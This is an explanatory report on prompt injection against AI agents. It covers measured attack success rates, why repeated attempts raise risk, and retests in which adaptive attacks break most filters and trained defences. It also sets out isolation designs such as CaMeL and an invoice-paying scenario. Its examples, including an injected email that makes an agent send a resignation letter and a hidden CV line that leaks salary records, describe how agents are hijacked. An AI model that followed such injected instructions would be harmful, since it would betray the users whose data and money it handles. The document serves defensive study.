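Fable 5.1's coding result also depends on a second model, the older Opus 4.8. To prevent misuse for hacking, a filter sends requests that look like cyberattacks to Opus 4.8, which answers them instead. In the test with the newer Shade, the filter redirected about 64% of requests. Every successful attack came through Opus 4.8, and none came through the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. The filter against misuse therefore sent many requests to a model that was more vulnerable to prompt injection.

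Fable 5.1 might not have resisted the diverted attacks. The filter decided which requests reached it, and the ones that looked most like hacking may also have been the most effective injections. On the Gray Swan benchmark, where the attacks were not trained on the scenarios, the success rate was nearly the same for requests that went to the older model, Opus 4.8 (0.06%), and those that Fable 5.1 answered (0.07%).

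More capable models were not always safer in these tests. Against Sonnet 5, which ranks below Opus 5 in Anthropic's range, the newer Shade succeeded in 19.47% of coding attempts and the browsing attacks succeeded 0.28% of the time. Both rates were lower than those for either model in the table. General capability rankings are therefore a poor guide for organisations choosing a model to read untrusted content.

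### Repeated attempts

In the screen-control test of Fable 5.1, attacks succeeded in 0.07% of 2,800 attempts, and at least once in 2 of the 14 scenarios those attempts covered. Even when the success rate per attempt is low, an attacker who is able to keep trying can have a substantial chance of eventually succeeding.

If attempts were independent and each had the same chance of success, *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts would be 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. In Anthropic's published figures for Opus 4.5 on an earlier set of Gray Swan attacks, a single attempt succeeded 4.7% of the time. The formula then gives 1 − 0.953¹⁰, or about 38%, for ten attempts and about 99% for a hundred. The measured rates were lower, at 33.6% and 63%.

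The attempts therefore did not all have the same, independent chance of success. Some cases must have been much harder to attack than others, so repeated attempts soon succeeded in the easy cases and then mostly failed in the rest. The figures fit well with a simple model in which attacks never work in 37% of cases and work 7.5% of the time in the other 63%. In this model, at least one attack succeeds in 4.7% of cases after one attempt, 34% after ten and 63% after a hundred. Other mixtures would fit too, so the figures don't prove that any case is completely safe.

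Under this two-group model, an attack on an agent in the vulnerable group will more likely than not succeed within ten attempts, and almost certainly within a hundred. Attacks on agents in the other group never succeed. The 4.7% average in the system card therefore understates the risk for operators in the first group and overstates it for those in the second, and operators would not know which group their agent was in.

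The February result for Opus 4.6 follows the same pattern. If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, at least one would almost certainly have succeeded well before the 200th, but the measured success rate after 200 attempts was 78.6%. That equals 11 out of 14, and Anthropic's later tests used 14 screen-control scenarios. If the earlier test used the same number, attacks succeeded in 11 scenarios within 200 attempts and failed in three. In a set that small, success in one more scenario would have raised the rate by seven points.

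Opus 5's results are closer to the formula. Its 0.4% success rate for one attempt would give 5.8% for 15, and the measured rate was 4.8%. But the formula and a mixture of easy and hard cases give similar answers over so few attempts, so the 15-attempt figure is not a sound basis for predicting the rate after a thousand.

Whether an attack succeeds depends on chance as well as on the difficulty of the case. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks against the same models, the attacks did not always work again. A model can respond differently to the same text, so an attacker whose message fails may succeed by sending it again unchanged. An operator can reduce this risk by limiting the number of tries, for instance by blocking a sender after the first suspicious message. Anthropic notes that repeated attempts make real attackers more likely to be caught.

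An attacker can instead make one attempt on each of many targets. The Fable 5.1 system card gives the example of a single email sent to a thousand inboxes. If the recipients use the same assistant in similar ways, an email that works on one assistant will probably work on many others. With an average success rate of 0.1%, the average would be one victim per thousand inboxes, but most emails might have no victims while a rare one has hundreds. Losses would then come in clusters, so a year with few losses would be weak evidence that the next year will also have few.

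### From success rates to losses

The damage from prompt injection depends on how many attacks agents encounter, how often those attacks succeed, and how much harm each successful attack does. These experiments measure only how often attacks succeed, under conditions the researchers chose.

How often attacks succeed in deployment depends heavily on how many of the documents an agent reads are hostile. Suppose an agent reads 1,000 outside documents a day and follows 0.1% of the injections it meets. If every document contained an injection, an attack would succeed about once a day. If one document in 10,000 did, a success would take about 27 years on average, but there would still be about ten successes a day across 100,000 such agents. Laboratory experiments can measure the 0.1%, but estimating the share of hostile documents requires evidence from outside the laboratory, such as scans of the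 web for planted instructions.

The harm a successful attack would cause is just as uncertain. The competition weighted every scenario equally, whether the agent hid an email or put a back door into a program. Anthropic checked the successful browsing attacks by hand and judged them all low in severity. In a real deployment, the harm would depend on the agent's tools and permissions, which a test scenario fixes in advance.

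These experiments also don't compare prompt injection with ordinary security weaknesses. Criminals might ignore a highly vulnerable agent if other weaknesses are easier to exploit. Attacks on a model that resists 99% of injections could still cause large losses if they became the easiest way to reach something valuable.

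## Experiments on training, marking and filtering

Developers have tried to stop models from following injected text by marking untrusted content so that the model recognises it, training the model to rank its sources of instructions, or having another model screen its input. All of these defences rely on a model's judgement, unlike deterministic controls. Most did very well in their designers' own tests, but most did badly when other researchers who knew how they worked attacked them.

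### Marking untrusted text

The easiest defence to apply changes only the prompt. *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (Hines, Lopez and colleagues, 2024) describes three versions of a method developed at Microsoft. The simplest puts a special symbol before and after the untrusted document and tells the model not to obey anything in between. The second, datamarking, replaces every space in the document with a special character, so the mark runs through the whole text. The third encodes the document, for example in base64, which looks like random letters and digits, and relies on the model to decode it.

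The researchers tested spotlighting on 1,000 documents, each containing a simple attack meant to make the model reply with one particular word. With GPT-3.5 and no defence, the attack worked more than half the time. Putting symbols at each end of the document cut that rate by about half, while datamarking cut it to 3.1% and encoding to zero when the task was to summarise the document. Datamarking did not affect GPT-3.5's scores on four ordinary language tests. Encoding lowered them badly, although GPT-4 still performed well with it.

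*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that, in tests on Google's model, spotlighting helped mainly by breaking up the tokens of the attack's wording. If that is right, the marks protect the model more by disrupting the attack's wording than by showing where the text came from, and an attack with different wording may still work.

### Training a model to rank instructions

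Developers can also train the model to favour some sources over others. In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI did this with two kinds of example. In the first, they split a harmless request, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, into pieces with different ranks and trained the model to answer as if the whole request had come from the developer. In the second, a low-ranked instruction conflicted with a higher-ranked one, and they trained the model to answer as if it had never seen the low-ranked instruction.

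After this training, GPT-3.5 Turbo resisted many more attacks, including jailbreaks, which were not in the training examples. It also refused some harmless requests. For web pages and tool results, the researchers assumed for simplicity that the model should ignore every instruction, even the useful ones in a bug report.

Because a fixed set of training examples covers only a fixed set of attacks, *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) generated new attacks during training. Each exercise contains a high-ranked rule, such as never revealing a PIN, and a blank for a lower-ranked message. An attacker model fills the blank and revises its message several times based on the responses of the model being trained. A short program then checks whether the final response broke the rule. Some exercises contain harmless requests that look forbidden, and the model loses its reward if it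 refuses them. When these exercises were left out, average robustness rose slightly, from 94.1% to 95.7%, but a helpfulness score fell from 77% to 61%.

To test the result, the researchers paid 127 people to attack GPT-5 Mini and revise their attacks as they went. The attackers succeeded in 36.2% of tasks against the original model, 11.7% against the retrained one, and 7.1% when a second copy of the retrained model checked its answers. They also made more attempts per task against the retrained model (52 on average, up from 33). The training also lowered the share of chats in which judges preferred GPT-5 Mini's answer to that of an older OpenAI model, o1, from 71% to 66%.

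These tasks tested rule-following in conversation, so the percentages do not carry over to an agent reading email. Resistance rose from 44% to 100% on OpenAI's own fixed set of agent injections, but only from 88% to 91% on a public benchmark. When Guo and colleagues trained a new attacker against the finished model, the attacker's success rate kept rising as it trained.

### Filters and the October 2025 retest

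A filter is usually a small classifier trained on harmless text and known attacks. It reads each document before the agent does and blocks anything suspicious. Developers can add one without changing the main model, but its false alarms can outnumber its correct detections. If one document in 10,000 is hostile and the filter wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones, it will raise about 100 false alarms for every attack.

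In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences, including four such filters. Ten were meant to stop prompt injection and two to stop jailbreaks. The researchers, who included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, designed adaptive attacks, which are tailored to the defence being tested. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of the defences. The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

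The table gives their results for agents running on Gemini 2.5 Pro. An adaptive attack counts as successful if any of up to 800 automated attempts at a scenario worked. The last column counts only the scenarios where an attempt worked. Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. MELON runs the agent a second time without the user's real request and blocks any tool call that appears in both runs.

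| Defence | User tasks completed | Fixed attack succeeds | Adaptive attack succeeds | Median attempts to first success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| Spotlighting | 75% | 28% | 99% | 14 |
| Prompt sandwiching | 73% | 21% | 95% | 14 |
| PromptGuard (filter) | 72% | 26% | 94% | 21 |
| Model Armor (filter) | 59% | 28% | 90% | 22 |
| Protect AI (filter) | 39% | 15% | 90% | 30 |
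| PIGuard (filter) | 39% | 0% | 71% | 46 |
| MELON | 58% | 0% | 89% | 20 |

PIGuard resisted attacks best, but with it the agent completed only about half as many of its users' tasks. PromptGuard made the agent almost no less useful, probably because it blocked so little. Even the fixed attack succeeded nearly as often as with no defence. Training did no better than filtering. Fixed attacks succeeded 2% of the time against MetaSecAlign, a version of the Llama model trained to resist injections, but adaptive attacks succeeded 96% of the time.

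The study also included a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. At least one participant succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both people and the automated attack attempted, while the automated attack succeeded in 69% of them. Only three people tried all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the automated attack.

Nasr and colleagues deliberately gave their attackers generous conditions, because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, not how much effort it would take. The automated attacker saw the agent's responses and, for filters, the filter's confidence score. The underlying model also made a large difference. On GPT-5 Mini, the automated attack succeeded in 75% of scenarios with no defence and 47% with spotlighting, which fits poorly with the researchers' conclusion that defences based on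 prompting add no robustness. But results varied a lot between runs, so chance may explain part of that gap.

### Tracing an action to its cause

Filters look for suspicious text, and a well-written injection may contain none. *AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) instead checks whether each tool call the agent proposes came from the user's request or from something the agent fetched. Suppose a recruiter asks an agent to rank CVs, and after reading one, the agent proposes to email salary records to an outsider. AttriGuard reruns that step with the same request and action history, but with the fetched text rewritten to keep its facts and weaken its commands. For example, a sentence telling the reader to send a report becomes a statement that the text says someone should send it.

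If the agent proposes the same call again, the user's request was probably enough to justify it, and AttriGuard lets it through. If the agent doesn't repeat the call, AttriGuard blocks it and tells the agent to carry on with the user's task. Models vary their wording from run to run, so another model judges whether two similar calls are equivalent. The agent still works from the original documents, because the rewritten ones may have lost details it needs.

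None of the fixed attacks got past AttriGuard. Its designers, He and colleagues, then adapted the automated attack from Nasr and colleagues' study and allowed it 200 attempts at each of 61 scenarios. Against AttriGuard, it succeeded in four scenarios on Gemini 2.5 Flash (6.6%) and six on Llama 3.3 (9.8%). On the same Gemini model, it succeeded in 82% of scenarios against MELON and 52% against PIGuard. Allowing 500 attempts did not raise the success rate against AttriGuard. However, the designers were testing their own defence, and an outside team may find weaknesses that they missed.

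The extra run lengthened an average task from 11 seconds to 32 on Gemini, and from 14 to 41 on Llama. The share of ordinary tasks completed on Llama fell from 60% to 54%, with a drop of about 20 points in travel bookings, which need long chains of tool calls. The researchers measured these effects at a weaker setting than the one they used against adaptive attacks, so the effects would probably be slightly larger for a user who wanted the full protection.

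AttriGuard also excludes some cases by design. If a user tells the agent to complete the to-do list in a file, anyone who can edit the file can add a task, and the user's request will appear to justify it. AttriGuard also does not check text that the agent writes without calling a tool. It might stop a hidden line in a CV from making the agent leak salary records, but not from making it give the applicant a better score.

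### Training against an attacker model

OpenAI has focused more on the model itself. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how the company tests the agent in its Atlas browser, which can click and type on websites as the user would. OpenAI trained a language model to attack this agent, rewarding it when an attack succeeded. The attacking model proposes an injection, and a simulator shows it how the agent would act, along with the agent's private reasoning, which outsiders cannot see. The attacking model revises the injection several times before producing a final version.

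In one test, the attacker planted an email in a user's inbox. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent sent the chief executive a resignation letter instead. OpenAI trains new versions of the agent on attacks that succeed, and uses records of the attacks to improve its monitoring and other safeguards. It released a retrained agent in December 2025 but did not publish attack success rates from before and after the retraining. The company considers prompt injection "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and aims to keep making attacks harder. *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) describes a similar cycle for Google's office software, in which staff catalogue new attacks from testers, outside researchers and public reports, generate variants, and use these to retrain filters and the Gemini model.

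By July 2026 OpenAI had a stronger automated attacker. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, trained an attacker and a varied group of defending models against each other, so that each side had to keep improving. This took about as much computing power as the equivalent stage of training for a recent GPT-5 model. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT‑Red* (2026), reports that in a copy of the Gray Swan competition the attacker succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for humans. In the 2025 study people beat software, but the two studies counted success differently. Nasr and colleagues credited humans with a scenario if any one participant succeeded, while the OpenAI researchers compared average success rates.

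OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. In the copied competition, GPT-Red's success rate against the new model was below 4%. Wallace and colleagues also kept the strongest half of GPT-Red's attacks, and whole types of task, out of the training. In tests on these, GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of the attacks, although grading errors made a perfect score impossible in some tests. OpenAI found no loss of general ability and no rise in needless refusals. The tests of resistance all used attacks from GPT-Red, which also supplied the training attacks, and an attacker that works differently might succeed more often.

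### Whether newer defences hold up better

Several other teams repeated the comparison between fixed and adaptive attacks. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports that, averaged across a range of defences on a small Qwen model, the best fixed attack succeeded 21.7% of the time and the best adaptive attack 41.8%. *PIArena* (2026) reports that adaptive attacks also succeeded more often against nearly every defence it covers, and that defences which work on one benchmark often fail on another.

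*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes more than 20,000 attacks on nine set-ups in which a model had to keep secrets. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. When ordinary software checked the model's answers, no secrets leaked in 15,000 attacks. However, it is easy to program software to search an answer for a known secret, and it would be much harder to program it to recognise an email that the user did not want to send.

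*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, reports the most recent test. In it, 16 copies of a model searched together for a working injection, with up to 320 attempts per scenario. The attacker's goal in each of the 100 scenarios was a harmless action unrelated to the user's task, such as recording someone's blood pressure during a tutoring booking, so a model could not pass by recognising that the action was dangerous. With Gemini 4 Argon as the attacker, the models resisted the following shares of scenarios.

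| Model under attack | Resisted 150 attempts | Resisted all attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 31% | 6% |
| Kimi K3 | 5% | 1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 1% | 1% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 1% | 1% |

Gemini 4 Argon is harder to attack than the models before it. When Gemini 3.8 Flash attacked it, Argon resisted 150 attempts in every scenario. But Argon's greater ability also makes it a better attacker, and its resistance fell to 87% when it faced copies of itself. Kurakin and colleagues switched off Google's filters and other protections outside the model for these tests, so a complete product should do better. They still advise developers not to rely on model training alone.

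### What an imperfect defence is worth

A defence that a determined attacker can break may still stop most of the attacks people send. Nasr and colleagues consider filters useful against crude or opportunistic attempts. In their tests, the median successful attack on Gemini 2.5 Pro took 46 attempts with the PIGuard filter in place, compared with 13 without a defence. The attacker could see how the filter scored each attempt, whereas a criminal emailing a stranger's assistant would usually get no feedback.

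The best attacking models are also hard to obtain. In the Google DeepMind tests, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, which anyone can download, each succeeded against Gemini 4 Argon in about 3% of scenarios within 150 attempts, and DeepSeek's model succeeded in none. Argon succeeded against itself in 13%, but the researchers ran the attacking copy without the safety filters that ordinary customers face.

This protection is weaker against an attacker who sends the same injection to many users of one assistant, because the attacker only has to develop it once. Kurakin and colleagues also found that models that were better at hacking in general tended to write better injections, so these defences are likely to become easier to break as criminals get access to stronger models.

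For now, a defence that triples the work an injection takes may be enough to make a criminal look for a stolen password instead. Training and filtering could therefore help keep recorded losses from prompt injection low, even though none of these defences withstands a patient attacker.

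## Designs that limit what a hijacked agent can do

If a patient attacker can get past training and filtering, the damage depends on what the agent can do afterwards. Developers can decide much of that in advance with ordinary software, because the harness, not the model, opens files and sends messages. Most methods for doing this come from older branches of computer security.

### Matching privileges to whoever wrote the text

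In his NCSC post, David C repeats a rule from an exchange on X between Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes information from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. A stranger who emails a company has no right to open its files or pay its bills, so a model reading the stranger's email should have no tool for doing either. The harness can enforce this based only on who sent the email, without judging whether it is an attack. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* applies the strictest form of this idea in a proof where a monitor blocks every tool an injection could call.

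Many products could not work under the strict form of the rule. An assistant that reads suppliers' emails and pays their invoices would lose the ability to pay as soon as it opened the first invoice. The rule also depends on knowing who wrote the text. If an attacker has stolen a colleague's email account, the attacker's message gets the colleague's privileges.

The lethal trifecta is a narrower rule, aimed at data theft. It concerns the combination of private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) points out that a single tool can supply all three. A connector for the code-hosting site GitHub, for instance, could read bug reports that anyone can file, read private code, and publish changes that exposed it. Almost any tool that makes a web request can send data out, even if it only loads an image.

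Vendors promptly fixed almost all the data-theft flaws that Willison lists, usually by blocking the route by which data could leave. That works inside one company's product, but a user who connects tools from several makers can recreate the combination, and none of those makers can prevent it. Willison advises such users to avoid the combination entirely.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), from an industry body for developers of the most advanced models, suggests ways to break up the combination in an email assistant. The assistant could process only emails from trusted senders, see only part of the inbox, or write only to approved recipients. Any of these would make data theft harder, but none would necessarily stop the assistant from paying the wrong account, which can happen without any private data leaving the company. Meta's wider version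 of the rule covers that case.

### How CaMeL works

In 2023 Willison proposed splitting an agent between two models. A privileged model holds the tools and sees only the user's request, while a quarantined model reads the untrusted content and has no tools. Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich built on this split in CaMeL, published in 2025. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) illustrates the design with a user who asks an assistant to find Bob's address in the latest email and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting.

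The privileged model first turns the request into a short program in a restricted version of Python. The program fetches the latest email, asks the quarantined model to find Bob's address in it, and sends the reminder to that address. The privileged model writes the program before either model has read the email, so nothing in the email can add a step to the program.

An interpreter, which is ordinary software, then runs the program. It fetches the email and attaches tags to it. These tags record where a value came from and who may read it (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026, *CaMeLoT*). The quarantined model reads the email and returns an address, which the interpreter accepts only if it has the form of an email address. A hidden instruction in the email could make the quarantined model return the wrong address, but that model has no tools to do anything else. The privileged model never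 sees the address, because its program refers to it only by a variable name.

Before sending the reminder, the interpreter checks a policy, a short function that allows or refuses the call based on the tool, its inputs and their tags. The address came from an email, so it carries the email's untrusted tag. If the policy allows messages only to trusted recipients, the interpreter sends the reminder when the address is on the user's list and can otherwise ask the user to approve it.

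Willison's original design had no such check. Debenedetti and colleagues noticed that an attacker could get the quarantined model to return the attacker's address, and a correct plan would then send the user's document there. CaMeL uses a fixed program to protect the choice of steps, and tags and policies to protect the values that go into them.

### Results on AgentDojo

Two teams with rival designs have run CaMeL on the AgentDojo benchmark. *ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) compared CaMeL with an unprotected agent using the same model.

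| Model | Attacks succeeding, unprotected | Attacks succeeding, CaMeL | Ordinary tasks completed, unprotected | Ordinary tasks completed, CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-max | 21.2% | 0% | 66.3% | 43.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 15.5% | 0% | 59.8% | 37.1% |

*SecureClaw* (2026) reports that none of 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL. With CaMeL, the agent completed 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 59 for the paper's own system.

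These results of zero successful attacks are stronger evidence of security than the zeros that filters scored before other researchers attacked them, because CaMeL's privileged model never reads the attack, so rewording it cannot add a step to the program.

The loss of usefulness is less certain. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL's task performance on AgentDojo as comparable to that of an ordinary agent, but in tests by Li and colleagues it reduced the number of completed tasks by more than a third. Researchers have little reason to optimize a competitor's system, which may explain some of the difference. Whether CaMeL's policy checks were switched on may explain more. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, report that switching them on halves CaMeL's usefulness on AgentDojo's banking tasks. A test without them would overstate CaMeL's usefulness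 and omit the checks that stop a document from being sent to the wrong address.

Attacks also disrupt an unprotected agent's work, which narrows the gap. Under attack, the unprotected Qwen3-max agent completed 55.2% of its tasks and CaMeL completed 45.2%. CaMeL also increased the average time on a sample of 200 test cases from about 6 seconds to 82, which Li and colleagues attribute to repeated model calls to write and run the code.

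CaMeL did worse on benchmarks with attacks that AgentDojo doesn't include. One benchmark spreads an attack over several records so that the harmful action looks like a necessary step in the job. These attacks succeeded 35.2% of the time against CaMeL on Qwen3-max, down from 76.3% without protection. Another hides instructions in tool descriptions, and there CaMeL cut the success rate from 38.1% to 12.3%. A planner has to read the tool descriptions before it can write a program, so a poisoned description can probably reach it before any isolation begins.

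### Where the isolation runs out

CaMeL must plan before it reads the data, so it cannot do some tasks. If a user asks an assistant to do whatever the latest email requests, for example, the planner cannot work out the steps because it cannot read the email. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes such tasks as a fundamental limitation of designs that separate planning from reading.

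The same paper adapts CaMeL to agents that operate a screen, where the planner has to anticipate every pop-up and failed click without seeing any of them. The planner's programs averaged about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 on AgentDojo. On OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary computer tasks, the design kept up to 57% of the performance of the best models. It is still open to an attack that Foerster and colleagues call branch steering. If the program includes a step for closing cookie notices, an advertisement that looks like one can get the agent to click on it, even though the agent is following its plan exactly. Policies don't do much to prevent this, because a click has no fixed meaning that a rule could refer to.

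CaMeL's protection of secrets also has gaps. Garby and colleagues show that its data tracking follows the branch of a program that runs and misses what a skipped branch reveals. They also show that each refusal reveals a little about the data behind it, and that these leaks can add up because CaMeL can retry. The Frontier Model Forum therefore overstates the case when it describes CaMeL as always knowing exactly where each piece of data came from. An attacker would first need some influence over the program, which CaMeL's isolation makes difficult, so the guarantee is incomplete but theft through these gaps seems unlikely.

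*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* gives a computer-checked proof that a tagged two-model agent keeps private notes secret no matter how the quarantined model behaves. The guarantee holds if an attacker can see only which tool the interpreter refused to call, but fails if the attacker can also see the values in the refused request. Operators who log blocked calls in detail should therefore keep outsiders from reading those logs.

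Somebody also has to write the policies and keep them up to date, a burden that CaMeL's designers acknowledge. Willison, who has worked in application security for two decades, says he has trouble thinking such rules through himself. The policies are also limited in what they can express, because each one checks a single tool call as it happens. Nikolaou and colleagues give the example of a security team that requires an agent to resolve or escalate every incident ticket before it finishes. CaMeL has no natural way to express that rule. Their extension of CaMeL translates the whole program into a formal model and checks it against such rules before the program runs. This also catches plans that would fail at the last step, before they have used any tools.

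*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) shows that protecting each agent with CaMeL does not protect a group of connected agents, because an injection that one agent reads can influence the steps another takes.

Some of these faults look repairable. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) argues that features of Python make programs hard to analyse and recommends a purpose-built language. Garby and colleagues have since built one, with machine-checked proofs that its tracking has no such leaks. An agent written in that language was as useful on the banking tasks as CaMeL without policies, even though the agent's own checks were always on. Only two of 1,296 attacks on the agent succeeded.

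### Looser forms of isolation

Other designs let the agent adjust its plan as it works but restrict what information reaches it. In *AGENTSYS* (Wen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), the main agent hands each tool call to a worker with a separate context. The worker reads the full result and returns only fields in an agreed format, such as a date or a price, and ordinary software rejects anything else. With this isolation alone, 2.19% of attacks on AgentDojo succeeded, and further checks reduced that to 0.78%. The agent completed 64.4% of ordinary tasks, compared with 63.5% without protection.

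Keeping the raw text out of the agent's context may help partly because an injection that enters the context stays there and can take effect at each later step. In unprotected four-step tasks, Wen and colleagues found that injections succeeded 61% of the time when they arrived at the first step, 15% at the second and 6% at the third.

In ToolFence, proposed by Li and colleagues, a model that sees only the user's request lists which tools the job requires, how many times they may be used, and where each sensitive value must come from. Ordinary software then checks every call against the list. If a call needs a permission not on the list, a separate model decides whether the user's request justifies adding it. No AgentDojo attack succeeded, and the agent on Qwen3-max completed 64.3% of ordinary tasks, taking 1.63 times as long as usual.

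Without the check on where values came from, the attack success rate on another benchmark rose from 5.1% to 24%. Limiting which tools an agent can call is therefore not enough if an attacker can choose the recipient. Attacks spread over many records still succeeded 29.4% of the time on Qwen3-max, partly because the reviewing model could approve permissions that were too broad. Both designs scored far higher than CaMeL on usefulness, but their own designers ran the tests. Both also rely on a model's judgement for some decisions, and an attacker can influence that judgement, as the retests of filters showed.

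### Patterns for narrower jobs

A developer who knows exactly what an agent is for can often use a simpler design. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six designs based on the principle that untrusted text an agent has taken in must not be able to trigger any harmful action.

| Pattern | Restriction | What an injection can still do |
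|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Nothing through the results |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before reading outside data | Change the content of an action, such as the text of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model without tools reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Get its own document misjudged |
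| Dual LLM | The model with tools handles untrusted results only by name | Falsify those results |
| Code then execute | The model writes a program before any outside data arrives (CaMeL is an example) | Falsify the data the program handles |
| Context minimisation | The system deletes the user's prompt before the model writes its answer | Affect earlier steps, such as the database search |

The paper applies these to ten products, including a CV screener like the recruiter's. With map-reduce, a separate model scores each CV. An applicant can still inflate their own score with a hidden line, but cannot lower anyone else's. A dishonest CV without hidden text could have the same effect.

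The email assistant is harder to secure. It can usually plan its actions from the user's request alone, so planning before it reads any email does little to limit its usefulness. But if the user asks it to reply to an attacker's email, an instruction hidden in that email may still change the reply. The reply could then send the attacker private information in characters that the user cannot see.

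Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that general-purpose agents can offer reliable guarantees with current language models. They recommend building agents for particular applications and combining several design patterns.

### Guarding the way out

OpenAI cannot apply that advice to its general-purpose assistant without turning it into a different product. It instead uses source-and-sink analysis, an established method in software security. A source is any way for an attacker to influence the system, such as a web page the agent reads. A sink is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context, such as sending a message. An attack needs both, so a developer who cannot make the sources safe can still add safeguards to the sinks.

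For ChatGPT, the sink that matters most often is a web address. When an agent opens a link, the website receives the full address, so an attacker can try to get the agent to put private information in it. This can also happen in the background when a page loads an image, so the user may not notice. A safeguard called Safe Url looks for addresses that would send information from the conversation to an outsider.

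The main test in OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) is whether a link's exact address is already known to be public. An automated crawler, with no access to users' conversations or accounts, keeps a record of public addresses, and the software checks this record before the agent opens a link on its own. If the address is there, somebody published it independently of the conversation, so it is unlikely to contain the user's secrets. If it is missing, ChatGPT either looks for another source or shows the user a warning.

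A list of trusted websites would be simpler, but a link that starts on a trusted site can end on an attacker's, because many respectable sites forward visitors elsewhere. A short list would also produce constant warnings, which people learn to click through. The chosen method has some of that problem too, because OpenAI requests confirmation for every link to a website that has asked not to be catalogued.

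The check does not address false or manipulative content on a page that the agent is allowed to open. OpenAI applies it to browsing in Atlas and to Deep Research. Small applications that ChatGPT builds run in a sandbox that detects unexpected communications. OpenAI's posts give no figures for how many leaks the check has stopped or how often users approve a flagged link.

### Sandboxes, credentials, approval and logs

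A sandbox is a closed environment in which a program can reach only the files and network connections that its operator has allowed. If an injection takes over a coding agent in a sandbox with no stored passwords, the attacker can reach very little. Limits on outbound connections also block many ways of sending data out, whatever tool the agent tries, but they cannot stop misuse of a permitted channel. In a case study by Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, an agent analyses a company's databases in a sandbox, and private data can still leak through the charts and answers it is supposed to produce.

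Narrow credentials reduce what a hijacked agent can reach outside the sandbox. The Frontier Model Forum reports that some developers let users grant one-time access to sensitive information, or run an agent in a "logged out" mode without the user's credentials. A stricter version would issue each permission when a step needs it and revoke it straight afterwards. This suits a single job better than a recurring one. For example, an assistant that updates a calendar from the inbox needs access every morning, and if the user has to grant it each time, automating the task saves little effort.

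Human approval can stop an action that every other control allows, if the person notices something wrong. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think it fits an email assistant fairly well, because users expect to review a message before it goes out, though this is harder through a voice interface. It suits a coding agent less, because the user may not understand the commands, and a hijacked agent that needs approval to install a malicious package could instead mention the package in its code and leave the user to install it.

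People also stop reading permission prompts. According to Li and colleagues, users accept the vast majority of them. Willison notes that even Troy Hunt, a well-known security researcher, fell for a phishing email when he was jet-lagged. The Frontier Model Forum warns that approvals users click through may create only an illusion of oversight, and that several agents working in parallel produce too much for anyone to review line by line. Users are likely to read prompts more carefully if they appear only for payments and other actions that are hard to reverse.

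Logs can give early warning of an attack as well as help an investigation afterwards. David C expects attackers to need several attempts before an injection works, so a run of failed tool calls may reveal an attack before it succeeds. If an attack works the first time, logging can only limit how long the damage continues. Full logs also collect private material in one place, and the Frontier Model Forum lists monitoring that respects users' privacy as an unsolved problem.

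### An assistant that pays invoices

Suppose a company lets an AI assistant read its accounts mailbox and pay suppliers. One attacker sends an email with a hidden instruction to forward the company's contracts. Another hides an instruction to send money to a new bank account. A third sends a normal-looking invoice for printer toner that nobody ordered, with no hidden text.

| Control | What it stops | What remains |
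|---|---|---|
| The assistant loses its file and payment tools after opening outside email | Theft of contracts and all payments to attackers | Honest invoices go unpaid too |
| A separate model reads each email and returns only supplier, amount and invoice number | Any new step, such as forwarding contracts | A false amount or supplier |
| The bank account comes only from the company's supplier records | Payment to the new account | Overpayment of a real supplier, or a false entry in the records |
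| Outgoing email goes only to registered suppliers | Contracts sent to a stranger | Contracts sent to a supplier whose mailbox the attacker controls |
| The payment credential has a daily limit | Large losses in one day | Small losses, repeated |
| A person approves each payment | Whatever that person notices | Plausible invoices and busy afternoons |
| The company logs every email read and payment made | Nothing at the time | Losses until someone checks the log |

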